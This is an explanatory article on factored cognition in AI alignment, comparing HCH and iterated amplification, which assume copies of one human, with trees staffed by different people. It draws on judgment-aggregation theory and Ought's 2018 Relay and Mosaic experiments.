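# Consistency of factored cognition when different people answer different subquestions

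## One human copied, or many people: what the proposals assume

Factored cognition is a way of solving a cognitive task, such as answering a question or analysing a document, by splitting it into small subtasks. A separate worker handles each subtask and sees little or nothing of the rest. Researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, became interested in it because many tasks they want AI to perform are too large for one person to do or check.

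Ought, a research group that ran experiments on factored cognition between 2018 and 2020, gives a small example in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. A worker has fifteen minutes to answer "What is 351 × 5019?" She can ask "What is 300 × 5019?" and, say, "What is 51 × 5019?", then add the replies, 1,505,700 and 255,969, to get 1,761,669. Each subquestion goes to a separate worker, who can ask subquestions of her own, so whoever receives 51 × 5019 might pass on 50 × 5019. The root question and all the subquestions below it form a decomposition tree, and workers pass their answers back up it. In the field's terms, the worker who multiplies 300 by 5019 lacks context, because she knows nothing about the larger task beyond the text of her own subquestion.

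In arithmetic, it hardly matters who the workers are, because any two who make no mistakes will agree. On most questions, however, careful workers can disagree. Two theoretical proposals built on factored cognition, HCH and iterated amplification, avoid this problem by putting the same human in every position, whereas Ought's experiments use different people.

### HCH: a tree of Hughs

HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". Alignment researcher Paul Christiano published the definition in January 2016 and later posted it on the forum LessWrong in *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018). In the definition, a man named Hugh has a machine that answers every question by perfectly imitating how Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end.

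Christiano offered this as the best way he knew to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", though he acknowledged it had plenty of problems. Supporters have compared it to a house hunt. A buyer with unlimited time would inspect every neighbourhood in every city for safety, price and walkability. A buyer with many copies of himself could send one copy to look at each feature of each neighbourhood, have other copies combine the reports, and make the final choice himself. The comparison with long thought is only an intuition, since nothing in the definition guarantees that many short efforts can match one long one.

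Whether the chain of copies ever stops depends on how Hugh handles questions. Vaniver, a commenter on the post, pointed out that if Hugh passes each question on unchanged, the copies never do any work. If he answers what he can and splits what he finds too complicated, the process looks likely to finish. Another commenter, Richard Kennaway, suggested a stricter rule, in which Hugh resolves to ask only questions that are smaller, in some well-ordered sense, than the one he was given. Copying makes this rule much easier to adopt, because every copy of Hugh will have made the same resolution, whereas different people would have to agree on it beforehand.

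Even when the human is specified, more than one pattern of answers may satisfy the definition if questions can lead back to themselves. The commenter cousin_it imagined a "universal answer" that persuades whoever reads it to return the same answer, which would spread it through the whole tree. paulfchristiano agreed that in such cases HCH "isn't uniquely defined even once you specify H", where H is the human.

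Rafael Harth, also commenting under the post, made the human's place in the definition explicit. He described HCH as a family of schemes with two parameters, HCH(h, t), where h is a particular human and t is the time each copy has to think. A version cut off at a finite depth shows what h does:

- A₀(Q) is the answer that h gives to question Q alone, within time t.
- Aₙ(Q) is the answer that h gives to Q within time t when h can put questions to Aₙ₋₁.

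The same h appears at every depth. A tree staffed by different people has no single h, so its description would have to name the person at each position or give a rule for drawing people from a pool. Under such a rule, two runs of the same question could give different answers because of the draw alone.

Christiano also defined versions of HCH that someone might build. In one, an algorithm predicts what a human would say after consulting that same algorithm. In another, a market makes the prediction. Its many participants each have separate knowledge, but they are all trying to predict one human's answer. Many people can thus contribute to HCH without adding their own judgement of what a good answer is. The wording of these variants changes from Hugh to "a human", although the stated hope is still that the system will follow the judgement of "the human".

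### Iterated amplification: where the human enters

Nobody can run HCH as defined. Iterated amplification approaches something similar through training. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe it for a human expert H and a model X that learns to answer questions. They write Amplifyᴴ(X) for the combination of H with several copies of X. Training consists of four processes that run in parallel:

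1. The system draws a question Q. H asks a subquestion, X answers it, and they repeat this a fixed number of times before H writes the final answer A. The system stores the transcript.
2. A second model, H′, trains on the transcripts to predict H's decisions: which subquestions H asks and which final answer H gives.
3. H′ takes H's place and works with X on further questions. This yields many pairs of questions and answers without using up the human's time.
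4. X trains on those pairs, so that it learns to give by itself the answers that H′ and X reached together.

At first X answers at random, but H can answer some easy questions unaided, and X learns those answers. H can then split slightly harder questions into easy ones, and X learns the results, so it can answer a wider range of questions. If all goes well, the trained model approximates what Christiano and colleagues call "an exponentially large team of copies of H". The team is exponentially large because a tree with k subquestions per question has kⁿ positions n levels down. No one ever assembles the whole team, because each round of training carries out only one step of decomposition.

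The human therefore takes part twice, in person in the first process and through an imitation in the third. The method needs H because it has no external measure of a good answer. The standard is implicit in how H chooses subquestions and combines the replies, and X is supposed to learn both the standard and how to meet it.

In the paper's experiments, a hand-coded algorithm played H. It used a fixed procedure to split each of five kinds of algorithmic puzzle, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show whether humans can decompose interesting real-world tasks. The results also don't show whether different humans would decompose those tasks compatibly.

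Even so, some answers clashed. The researchers had H return a question mark whenever X's replies were inconsistent or inconclusive. In the network puzzle, H asks X for the first point on the path from x to y, then checks whether that point adjoins x, and returns the question mark if it does not. The same model answered every subquestion and a single program did all the splitting, so fallible copies of one worker can give inconsistent answers even when there are no differences between people.

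### What the single human does for the theory

Christiano and colleagues' longest worked example compares two designs for a public transit system. One branch of the tree compares how useful the designs are, down to the needs of particular routes and groups of passengers. Another compares costs, including disruption during construction and the trade-off between immediate and distant costs. Some subquestions are factual, such as what comparable projects cost to build. Others call for value judgements about how much risk to accept or how to weigh one benefit against another, and one item is to "evaluate our intrinsic time preferences".

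If copies of a single H fill every position, it is clear who "our" refers to. The copy who decides how heavily future costs should count has the same attitude to the future as the copy who later combines costs with benefits. The copies also don't differ in skill or in how they use language. If one reports that a design serves a district "poorly", the copy who reads the report would have used the word in the same way. H also knows from experience how finely to split a question, because the copy who receives a piece will find it exactly as hard as H would.

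Using a single human, H, settles whose judgement the output is meant to extend. The training process has no other standard, so replacing H with someone who cares more about cost and less about coverage changes which design is the right answer. An error can be measured against what H would have concluded with more time, but when several people answer the subquestions, it is unclear whose conclusion to measure against.

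Using copies of one human removes disagreements that come from differences between people, but not those that come from missing context. The copies share abilities and values but see different information. The copy estimating maintenance costs, for example, has not seen the passenger forecasts.

Neither Christiano's post nor the 2018 paper specifies what should happen if H stands for several different people. The closest discussion is a passage where Christiano and colleagues compare coordinating copies of X with managing a team of humans, and give reasons to expect the copies to be easier. The collaboration need not be efficient, because X can still learn from ten copies that do only 10% better than one. The copies need not work at the same time. And because they are all trained only to solve the problem they are given, nobody has to manage "incentives, politics, or conflicting preferences".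 This last reason depends on how the model was trained, and does not cover conflicting preferences among the people who supply the training answers. Christiano and colleagues do take some encouragement from human organisations, which often outperform individuals despite such conflicts, but members of an organisation can usually talk to each other and know what they are working on.

### Why one real person cannot staff a tree

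An experimenter who wanted to keep to the theory might ask one volunteer to play every position. The first obstacle is that the volunteer would have to wait for replies to her subquestions. In HCH a reply arrives at once, and Harth noted that the scheme would have to freeze time for the asker at every consultation. Ought considered three substitutes for use with real people. The first is to stop the worker's clock while she waits, but she will go on thinking, which defeats the purpose of a time limit. The second is to have her write a simple program in advance that combines the replies, which restricts what she can do with them. The third is to stop the clock and have a different person take over when the reply arrives, so that one worker handles everything up to the first subquestion, a second everything up to the next, and so on.

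Ought preferred the third option. It loses anything the first worker had in mind but did not write down, which Ought thought was probably acceptable as long as workers can leave notes. It also requires several people to fill even a single position in the tree, whereas in HCH one copy of Hugh fills each position.

Memory is another obstacle. Each copy in HCH starts with only the question it has received. A real person who answers one subquestion remembers it when she sees the next, and after ten of them she may well have guessed the root question. By then she has context the design was supposed to withhold. The reverse problem arises when a worker wants to ask an earlier colleague a follow-up question, or several alternative ones. Ought wrote that "humans are not functional data structures", meaning that an experimenter cannot save a person's state of mind and resume from it repeatedly.

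The remedy was again to use different people and rely on the written workspace to give them "roughly comparable mental states". This is a large assumption, because a newcomer will not gain her predecessor's skill from good notes, or learn a view about acceptable risk that nobody recorded, even if she can learn what her predecessor found. Ought also recognised that the gap widens if workers may delete or overwrite earlier material, because a single person would remember the old version, whereas a successor sees only the latest one.

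Even with no memory of earlier subquestions, one person could not fill every position in a large tree, because the work would take too long. Suppose each position takes fifteen minutes and asks five subquestions. Three levels then make 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 positions and a little under eight hours of work, which one person could do in a day. Five levels make 781 positions and about 195 hours. In the comments on HCH, cousin_it asked about a tree of ten levels in which each human thinks for a day and makes ten queries. That tree has 1,111,111,111 positions and would take one person roughly three million years.

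Iterated amplification avoids most of this because a model can start afresh as often as needed, and the human only has to take part in single steps of decomposition. It still needs examples of the human's decisions. In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, the hand-coded H received between 6,000 and 24,000 queries per task. At fifteen minutes each, 24,000 queries would take a person 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work, and Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more.

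### "A human" or "you specifically"

Readers of one of Ought's first experiments, in which programmers passed unfinished code along a chain of strangers, discussed this ambiguity online. One commenter doubted that humans were a safe starting point, since most people, given enormous power, would probably destroy themselves by accident. Another had taken some comfort in the thought that the tree would contain copies of oneself, so that the result would at least share one's own values, if nobody else's. A third explained that the idea was to train a model to give the answers a human would give, which need not make it a copy of anyone. The next question was whether the model was imitating "a human" or "you specifically", since imitating just any human would remove that comfort. The reply was that it must surely be a generic human, a model of an ensemble of people, because no other source could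 provide enough training data.

That reply included no figures, and it would be weaker if a model could learn to imitate one person from a few examples. The arithmetic above supports the reply for training that depends on fresh human decisions. Christiano and colleagues suggest that modelling H on realistic tasks might require a high-quality language model, and developers build such models from the writing of many people. In that case, the h in HCH(h, t) represents a blend of people even when one model fills every position in the tree, and their disagreements may reappear in the model's answers.

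## What it means for answers from different people to fit together

People in a decomposition tree will disagree, but their answers can still fit together. Two workers with opposite politics, for example, can add up a column of figures together. Answers don't fit together when one worker takes another's answer to mean something it wasn't meant to, or when the final answer depends on claims that cannot all be true.

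### Four kinds of inconsistency

If different people answer the subquestions for the city that must choose between two transit designs, their answers can fail to fit together in four ways.

The asker and the answerer may interpret a question differently. For example, one worker asks "What would the northern line cost?" because she needs the construction cost. A colleague looks up the annual cost of running the trains and replies "$40 million". Both were careful, but she can't tell from the reply that it answers a different question.

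Workers may also understand a question in the same way but apply different standards to a vague word in it. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes employees who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety measure, perhaps a guard against electrocution. They must judge, among other things, whether the danger is serious. If one employee calls any risk of death serious and another reserves the word for accidents that happen every few years, they can agree on every fact about the wiring and still give opposite answers. The same problem arises in forecasts when one worker uses "likely" for anything above 50% and the reader takes it to mean at least 80%.

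Answers may contradict each other. In the branch on benefits, a worker reports that the northern district will gain 20,000 people, so the line will be busy. In the branch on costs, another worker reports that the district's population will shrink, so land there will be cheap. The two forecasts cannot both be true, but whoever weighs costs against benefits may see only the conclusions that the line will be busy and the land cheap.

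Workers may also follow different working rules, which are habits they apply to questions on any subject. For example, when asked whether a tunnel route is free of contaminated soil, one worker answers "no" unless she finds proof that it is clean, while another answers "yes" unless he finds proof of contamination. If each surveys half the routes, a comparison of the routes will partly reflect who surveyed each one.

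The four overlap in practice. "Costs are high" and "costs are low" look like a contradiction, but the workers may have applied different standards to the same figure. The differences still matter when looking for a fault, because only a contradiction is visible from the answers alone. A checker has to know what the asker meant to catch a misread question. She has to know how each worker reached an answer to catch different standards or working rules, and workers often pass on only the answer.

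### Consistency, accuracy and agreement

Courts with several judges face a version of this problem, and Kornhauser and Sager (1986), in *Unpacking the Court*, drew distinctions that also apply to trees of subquestions. They call a body of legal rules consistent if no two rules contradict each other. The rules are coherent if they also follow from a fairly small number of general principles that form one recognisable view, and sound if those principles are also correct.

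Their example of consistency without coherence is American landlord law before a case called *Javins*. Courts had one rule for agreements between landlords and tenants and a very different one for most other two-party agreements. The rules never clashed because they covered different cases, but no single view of what an agreement requires explained both. Judge Skelly Wright applied the general rule to landlords, which made the law more unified but required departing from earlier landlord decisions.

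A tree can also be consistent but incoherent. Suppose one worker assesses suburban routes and values an hour of a passenger's time at $30, while another assesses city routes and values it at $15. The figures don't contradict each other, because they concern different passengers. But the total mixes two policies that nobody chose to mix, which favors the design with more suburban routes.

Even a fully coherent tree can be wrong. If every worker believes a mistaken report that the northern district is booming, their answers will fit together, and the city may build a line nobody uses. List's *Group knowledge and group rationality* distinguishes the rationality challenge, which requires a group's judgments to be consistent with each other, from the knowledge challenge, which requires them to track the truth.

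Using different people can make the first demand harder to meet and the second easier. List considers a group of 50 that must judge two premises. Each member is right about either premise 60% of the time. The whole group could vote on both premises, or half the group could specialise in each. Specialising leaves fewer votes on each premise but produces more reliable majorities as long as it raises each member's accuracy above about 64%. A tree that sends engineering questions to engineers may therefore be more accurate even if engineers and economists use words differently.

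Coherence does not require agreement either, since workers can differ on points that the tree never brings together. The person estimating tunnel costs and the person surveying passengers may disagree about banning cars from the city centre, which doesn't matter if no subquestion depends on it. Answers can also differ without conflicting. Kornhauser and Sager point out that "X prefers meat" is compatible with "Y prefers fish", whereas "meat is the healthier food" conflicts with "fish is the healthier food".

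A harmless difference in preference can cause problems in a tree of subquestions. One worker states how much risk she would accept from a new bridge, and another states how much he would accept from a new tunnel. Both statements can be true. But if the asker treats both as "acceptable risk" and compares the bridge with the tunnel, the comparison depends on two people's preferences, and the asker can't tell that from the figures.

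### What copies of one person guarantee

Filling every position with copies of one person removes much of this, because the copies have the same standards, use words the same way and follow the same working rules. If Hugh's answer depends only on the text in front of him, two copies who receive the same text will give the same answer wherever they are in the tree. The philosopher and economist Mongin (2018) notes a similar benefit in courts. When several judges decide a case, the result can depend on whether they vote on each issue or on the verdict, but with a single judge both methods always give the same result.

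The comparison with a single judge is inexact because she considers all the issues together and can revise her view of one in light of another. A copy who sees only one issue can't do this, so his answer can depend on which reports he has received. For example, one copy may reject a two-year closure of the main street, while another who has just read that the alternative is a ten-year closure may accept it.

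Kornhauser and Sager describe the same effect in an imaginary judge, Liza, who settles an obscure point of liability law in her 51st case and meets it again in her 451st. By then she may realise that a long line of her own contract decisions supports the opposite ruling. She might rule differently, although she is as competent and conscientious as before. The outcome therefore depends on when the case arrived, which Kornhauser and Sager call path-dependence. Copies of Hugh do not accumulate cases, but a copy who has received several reports on contracts differs from one who has received none, much as the later Liza differs from the earlier one.

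The same person can also answer a question differently when its wording changes. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, a 2019 article about learning human values by asking people questions, argues that different ways of asking will interact differently with people's biases. Asking whether someone prefers A or B may produce less accurate answers than asking which they prefer in light of a particular argument. In two experiments on ways of combining a group's judgments, Bonnefon gave the same participants judgments framed positively or negatively. The framing could reverse which method they preferred, with large swings in the final verdict they endorsed.

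In a tree, the asker chooses the wording. One copy of Hugh might ask "Is the bridge safe enough to open?" and another "Is the bridge too dangerous to open?" A person who dislikes committing himself could answer no to both. Using copies of one person guarantees the same answer to the same text, but not compatible answers to different wordings of the same question. A real person may not even answer the same text the same way on different days.

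### How mismatches compound

Small rates of misunderstanding add up quickly when an answer depends on many handoffs. If each handoff independently preserves the intended meaning with probability *p*, all *n* handoffs succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. A tree with three subquestions per question and three levels below the root has 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 links between an asker and an answerer. The table treats each link as one handoff, covering both the question and its answer.

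| Chance that one handoff succeeds | All 20 succeed | All 39 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

If each question and each answer has a separate 5% risk of failure, the same tree has 78 handoffs, and the chance that all of them succeed is about 0.02.

List uses the same arithmetic for accuracy. A person who judges each of *k* independent premises correctly with probability *r* gets all of them right with probability *r*ᵏ, which is 0.29 for two premises at *r* = 0.54. If a group votes on each premise separately, the chance of getting everything right approaches 1 as the group grows, provided that members err independently and are right more often than not. This requires a truth that all the voters are trying to find. A vote on whether a danger is "serious" may reflect only how most of the voters use the word,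 which may differ from how the asker uses it.

The alarming figures in the table rest on assumptions that are all open to question, and independence is the least plausible. Handoffs in one tree share a root question, a set of instructions and often some of the workers, so failures are likely to cluster. If half of all trees start from a clear question, with 99% of handoffs succeeding, and half from an unclear one, with 91% succeeding, the average is still 95%, but the share of trees in which all 39 handoffs succeed rises from 0.14 to about 0.35. The average tree still has about two failures, but most failures occur in the trees with unclear questions. Some shared failures do not affect coherence at all. If every worker misreads a term in the same way, the answers still fit together, although they answer the wrong question.

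The formula also assumes that failed handoffs are never repaired, but an asker who expects a cost in the hundreds of millions and receives "$40,000" can ask again. If askers catch and correct half of all failures, the success rate per handoff rises from 95% to 97.5%, and the chance that all 39 handoffs succeed rises to 0.37. If they catch and correct four-fifths, that chance rises to 0.68. But askers can only repair what looks wrong to them. A reply of "not serious" looks the same whichever standard produced it, so repair probably works worst for mismatches that come from differences between people.

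Only three handoffs separate a worker at the bottom of this tree from the root, and if each succeeds 95% of the time, all three succeed 86% of the time. Handoffs also differ in how much they matter. If workers higher up average many small estimates, one garbled estimate barely moves the total. If one transit design costs twice as much as the other, the ranking can stay the same despite several misunderstandings. But if the root question is whether every part of a bridge is sound, one misread report can reverse the answer. A misunderstanding just below the root is worse than one at the bottom because it can misdirect a branch of 13 workers.

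Errors can also cancel out. If a chain of 20 handoffs carries a single yes or no, with a 5% chance of reversal each time, the final answer is right whenever the number of reversals is even. That happens 56% of the time, which is little better than a coin toss, although only 36% of chains have no reversals.

Given these corrections, *p*ⁿ is a poor estimate of how often real trees go wrong. But it does show that a rate of misunderstanding two colleagues would hardly notice can ruin a long chain, and that the outcome depends heavily on whether workers can notice and repair misunderstandings.

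### The discursive dilemma

Clearer questions and more careful workers would prevent many of these failures. But a problem first noticed in courts can arise even when everyone understands every question and makes no reasoning errors.

Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, use a contract case to illustrate how answers from different people can fail to fit together. The defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. Judge X accepts both points. Judge Y finds a breach but no valid contract, and Judge Z finds a valid contract but no breach. Two of the three judges accept each point, so a court that votes on each point finds the defendant liable. But two of the three think the defendant is not liable, so a court that votes on the verdict reaches the opposite result. Judgment aggregation, the theory of how groups combine their members'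 judgments, calls voting on the points the premise-based procedure and voting on the verdict the conclusion-based procedure.

Kornhauser and Sager named this conflict the doctrinal paradox. They write that it can in principle affect any group of three or more people whose decision breaks into at least two parts. Grossi and Pigozzi (2012) credit Pettit with recognising that the problem extends well beyond courts and with naming the general version the discursive dilemma. *The One and the Many* (Kornhauser and Sager, 1993) recommends that courts use a "metavote", in which the judges discuss which procedure suits the case and then vote on it. Workers in a tree never meet, so whoever designs the tree chooses the procedure for them.

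List and Pettit proved that the difficulty goes beyond majority voting. Their theorem concerns two or more people who judge at least the propositions P, Q, "P and Q" and the negation of "P and Q". Each person's judgments are complete (the person accepts every proposition or its negation), consistent (never both) and deductively closed (the person also accepts any listed proposition that follows from the ones already accepted). A rule for combining these judgments should plausibly meet three conditions:

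- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of such judgments.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if people swap sets of judgments with each other.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on what the members think of that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

No rule can satisfy all three conditions and always produce group judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed.

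A tree staffed by different people avoids this result by giving up anonymity and systematicity. List calls the arrangement a "distributed premise-based procedure". Members specialise in different premises, the specialists in each premise vote on it, and the group derives its conclusion from the results. A tree with one worker per subquestion is the special case in which each premise has a single specialist. It gives up systematicity because someone derives the answer to the root question instead of putting it to a vote. It gives up anonymity because it matters who judges which premise.

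How much it matters is clear from the smallest case. The root question is whether A and B are both true, and three people hold these views:

| | A | B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Person 2 | yes | no | no |
| Person 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If one person answers the whole question alone, one of the three possible choices gives a yes. If a tree sends A and B to different people and the root worker accepts their replies, there are six possible assignments:

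| Who judges A | Who judges B | Answer to the root |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Person 2 | no |
| Person 1 | Person 3 | yes |
| Person 2 | Person 1 | yes |
| Person 2 | Person 3 | yes |
| Person 3 | Person 1 | no |
| Person 3 | Person 2 | no |

Splitting the question has raised the chance of a yes from one in three to one in two, although nobody has changed their mind. The fourth assignment is the strangest because persons 2 and 3 together produce a yes, even though each would say no if asked about both A and B.

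The tree's answer can even go against everyone's view. In List and Pettit's workplace example, the employees should give up the pay rise only if the danger is serious, the safety measure is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of three employees rejects a different one of these points and accepts the other two, so all three would vote against giving up the pay rise. If each employee judges a different point, two of the six assignments give three yeses, and the tree's answer is to give up the pay rise.

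Majority voting can give consistent answers where such a tree does not. List and Pettit report that majority votes never conflict in this way if the number of people is odd and they can be lined up so that, for every proposition, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it. In their example, three of five people accept P and reject Q, while the other two accept Q and reject P. Majorities accept P and reject both Q and "P and Q", which is consistent. But if one person judges P and another judges Q, the tree answers yes to "P and Q", which none of the five believes, in 6 of the 20 possible assignments.

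### Can a tree contradict itself?

A defender of factored cognition might answer that the dilemma is about voting, and a tree doesn't put its root question to a vote. Nobody asks persons 1, 2 and 3 for their views on "A and B", so nobody records a majority against it. When persons 2 and 3 supply the answers, the tree contains A, B and "A and B", which are consistent. The defender is right as a point of logic, and List includes the distributed procedure among those that allow a group to meet the rationality challenge.

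Even so, the final answer depends on who answered which subquestion. Two runs of the same question can give opposite results, each free of contradiction, and the reader cannot tell which to prefer. A tree that draws its workers at random is not a rule in List and Pettit's sense, because such a rule always turns the same individual judgments into the same group judgment.

Whether this is a defect depends on why the workers differ. If A is a claim about soil, B is a claim about interest rates, and persons 2 and 3 are the relevant experts, their combined yes is more credible than either person's own verdict on the whole question. Combining knowledge this way is a good reason to divide the work. But if persons 2 and 3 differ because one tolerates more physical risk and the other more financial risk, their combined yes reflects a tolerance for both that neither of them has. More time to think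 would not necessarily lead either of them to that answer.

The answer also depends on how someone splits the question. *Decision framing in judgment aggregation* (Cariani, Pauly and Snyder, 2008) adapts the German parliament's 1991 debate about moving from Bonn to Berlin. In its example, a committee of three decides whether parliament and government should both move, assuming that each will end up in one of the two cities. One member wants both to move, one wants only parliament to move, and one wants only the government to move. If the committee votes on parliament and the government separately, a majority supports each move, so the premise-based procedure results in both moving.

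The committee could instead ask whether parliament should move and whether the two should be in the same city. Two yeses again mean that both move, but only the first member wants them together, so the procedure returns no. In a tree that gives each subquestion to a different member, the first split produces a yes in three of six assignments and the second in one of six. Copies of any one member would give the same result with either split, provided their opinions did not shift with the wording. Cariani and colleagues see no reason to think that every decision has one privileged formulation, so a tree's designer cannot always choose between splits by looking for the natural one.

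The defence also assumes that the root worker accepts the replies she gets. Person 3, who rejects A, might be the root worker and receive a yes on A from person 2. She could accept that reply and answer yes to the root question. She could also reason backwards that, because she believes A and B are not both true, one of the replies must be wrong. List and Pettit observe that "one individual's conclusion may be another's premise". Unless all workers follow the same rule about when to overrule a reply, the root answer depends on who combines the replies as well as on who gives them.

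Unlike these replies, answers to repeated subquestions can show that a single tree contradicts itself. Large trees tend to need the same facts in several places. In the transit comparison, for example, the costs and benefits branches both need a population forecast. If 80% of the available workers would answer yes to a question and 20% no, two workers drawn at random from a large pool will disagree 32% of the time. If five workers each answer the question in a different place, at least two will disagree 67% of the time. Ought (2020) found high variance between participants' judgments in an experiment on evaluating arguments, and blamed it for brittle results. The contradictions may also be hard to spot, because the repeated question may be worded differently each time and no worker sees both branches.

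A fixed panel that votes on every question would avoid this fault. Kornhauser and Sager imagine three judges with incompatible theories of free speech, who rule on a ban on misleading advertisements, a ban on leaflets in public places and a ban on corporate campaigning in referendums. The judges split two to one in each case, with a different majority each time. Together, the rulings match no judge's theory, and they need not follow from any unified set of principles. But if one of the cases returns, the same judges will vote as before, so the court will repeat its ruling.

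The result changes if the three judges sit alone. If two of them heard the same one of these cases separately, they would disagree in two of the three possible pairings. A tree that sends each subquestion to whichever worker is free resembles judges sitting alone, even if each worker is as consistent as each judge.

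## Handing work from person to person: Ought's experiments of 2018

By mid-2018, Ought had software for building decomposition trees but had tried it only informally, with one person playing every role. The staff thought they should already have run trials with several people. They planned to have a human manager hand out subquestions to about five participants, as a low-effort way to find out how much harder the work becomes when each worker is actually isolated from the others.

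In the second half of 2018, Ought ran two experiments with more participants. In Relay, programmers worked on a puzzle one after another and passed on their notes and code. In Mosaic, a group answered reading questions through a tree of subquestions. Both are examples of factored generation, in which people produce an answer by splitting up the task itself. Ought (2018) reported that participants spent about 100 hours in total, divided evenly between the two experiments.

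| | Relay | Mosaic |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | A chain of people | A tree of subquestions |
| What a worker sees | The problem, with all notes and code so far | One subquestion at a time |
| Usual time per turn | 10 minutes | 90 seconds |
| Tasks | Mathematical programming puzzles | Mostly reading comprehension |
| People | About 100 volunteers, often strangers | 7 to 10 per session, mostly from AI research organisations |

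Ought called both of them "exploratory experiments", meant to improve the software, the strategies and the choice of questions, and to build intuition. They did not aim to provide substantial evidence for or against factored cognition. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who led Ought, later explained that he had wanted good feedback on the setup, which changed a lot from week to week, and that it would have been a mistake to stop refining it and scale up. The results therefore can't supply a value for *p*, the chance that a handoff succeeds. They are more useful as examples of individual handoffs, including some that worked and some that didn't.

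### Relay: ten minutes each

Relay ran from September to November 2018. Ben Goldhaber built the web app and ran the games. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of problems that require both mathematical insight and working code. A simple one asks how many ways one hundred can be written as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player received only the problem and had ten minutes to write notes in a shared document and code in an editor. A new player then took over the notes and code for ten minutes, and so on until someone computed the right answer, which the site could confirm automatically.

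Players decided how to use their ten minutes. They could write code, tidy the notes, or split the problem into tasks for others. Ought wanted to see what strategies people would come up with when the software did not force them into a tree of questions. Players also had far more context than workers in a tree would have, because each player could look at the original problem and everything earlier players had left, though she might not have been able to take it all in.

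Ought reported in December 2018 that 98 people had signed up and made 281 attempts on 40 problems, about 47 hours of work in total. They solved four of the problems. A July 2020 write-up gives 103 players and 48 hours, with the same 40 problems and four solutions. The discrepancy is too small to affect any conclusion. The earlier figures are at least consistent with each other, since 281 ten-minute turns take just under 47 hours.

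Players solved only four of the 40 problems, but many of the problems received little work. The organisers estimated that one of them, working alone, would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem, so a chain would need two to nine turns even if nothing were lost at the handoffs. The average problem received seven turns. Fifteen received fewer than five, or at most 40 minutes of work, and a lone programmer might well have failed to solve many of those in that time. The write-up concludes only that Relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person working alone. Nobody had made a rigorous comparison, and Goldhaber could not tell whether the choice of problems, the teams or the software explained the low success rate.

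### The bug that 41 players did not fix

Some chains went well. Players solved the problem "Prize Strings" in three turns by quickly building on each other's work. Seven people kept improving a heavily mathematical solution to "Empty Chairs", but did not finish it. Thirteen attempts at "A Scoop of Blancmange" produced an answer that was off by only 0.00000001.

The longest chain had 41 players. Their problem, "Pandigital Step Numbers", concerns numbers that contain every digit and in which neighbouring digits differ by one. The players made substantial progress but never fixed a bug in one line of their program. The program kept a true-or-false mark for each digit, and the faulty line set the mark for a number's first digit to false instead of true. Forty-one ten-minute turns come to almost seven hours, more than four times the longest estimate for one person. The organisers thought the bug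 had probably contributed to the failure, and that ten minutes was too short to find it easily in such a large and complex problem.

The bug was an ordinary mistake, not a difference of opinion, but it had much the same effect as a misread answer in a tree. Later players built on a line that did not do what they thought it did.

If 40 players in a row each had an independent 10% chance of finding the bug, it would survive all of them only about 1.5% of the time. So either a player introduced the bug late in the chain, or each player's chance of finding it was well below 10%. A low chance is plausible, because finding a bug often requires understanding both the problem and the code, and a new player starts out understanding neither. The chances were probably not independent either, since each player who added code without noticing the bug left the next one more of it to search.

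Handing the code to strangers made this worse. A programmer working alone knows which parts of her program she has tested and which she wrote in a hurry. Ought observed that players found it hard to be confident that earlier players had not introduced bugs, and that some had. A newcomer could spend her turn checking the code or extending it, but rarely had time for both. The root worker in a tree has a similar choice when she doubts a reply, although a Relay player could at least inspect the code.

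### Notes too long to read

The shared document was meant to record what the code didn't show, such as failed ideas and plans nobody had carried out. On some problems it grew too long to be useful. One player later recalled opening ten-page documents that listed everything earlier players had tried, with no clear next step. In a few cases the player spent the whole turn reading and had no time to restate the problem for the next person.

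Accumulating notes can quickly stop a chain. Suppose each player reads all the existing notes, works for the rest of her ten minutes, and adds notes that take another minute to read. The first player gets ten minutes of work done, the second nine, the third eight, and the eleventh none. The chain can do at most 55 minutes of work, however many people join it, so it can't solve a problem that needs 90 minutes of thought unless someone shortens the notes.

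Players noticed the difficulty and began to deal with it without instructions. In the early rounds, some labeled their notes in square brackets or struck out passages to show later players what to read and what to ignore. On a problem titled "Prime Triples Geometric Sequence", players spent several turns cleaning up a messy document and writing out the next steps. Goldhaber, who also played, remembered leaving haphazard notes at first and said the group developed a shared shorthand over time.

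The shorthand only helps if the next player reads it the way the last one meant it. A struck-out paragraph might mean that an idea failed or that someone has finished the task it describes. A player who guesses wrong will either repeat the work or abandon a sound approach. Players who have seen the convention a few times are unlikely to make this mistake, but a newcomer with only ten minutes has little time to learn it.

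The player who complained of ten-page documents made the most progress when a predecessor had left one or more clear next steps. On one problem about primes, the next step was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime. A player could do this in ten minutes without understanding the full problem, and there was very little to misinterpret. Two programmers may write the test differently, but if neither makes a mistake, their tests will give the same result for every number.

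Some work is harder to separate from the rest. Someone has to understand the problem to see that it needs a primality test, and tracking down a bug is even harder to hand to a person who knows only a fragment. The clean handoffs in Relay therefore depended on earlier players who had used their turns to understand the whole problem and were willing to leave the coding to others.

### Players who differed in skill and habits

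Ought's *Factored Cognition*, the project's main page, describes assistants who are all copies of one person, equally capable and motivated. But Relay's volunteers varied widely in their skill at Project Euler problems, and Ought noted that some could not have solved the problems even without splitting them up. This made it hard to tell whether a chain had failed because the problem was split.

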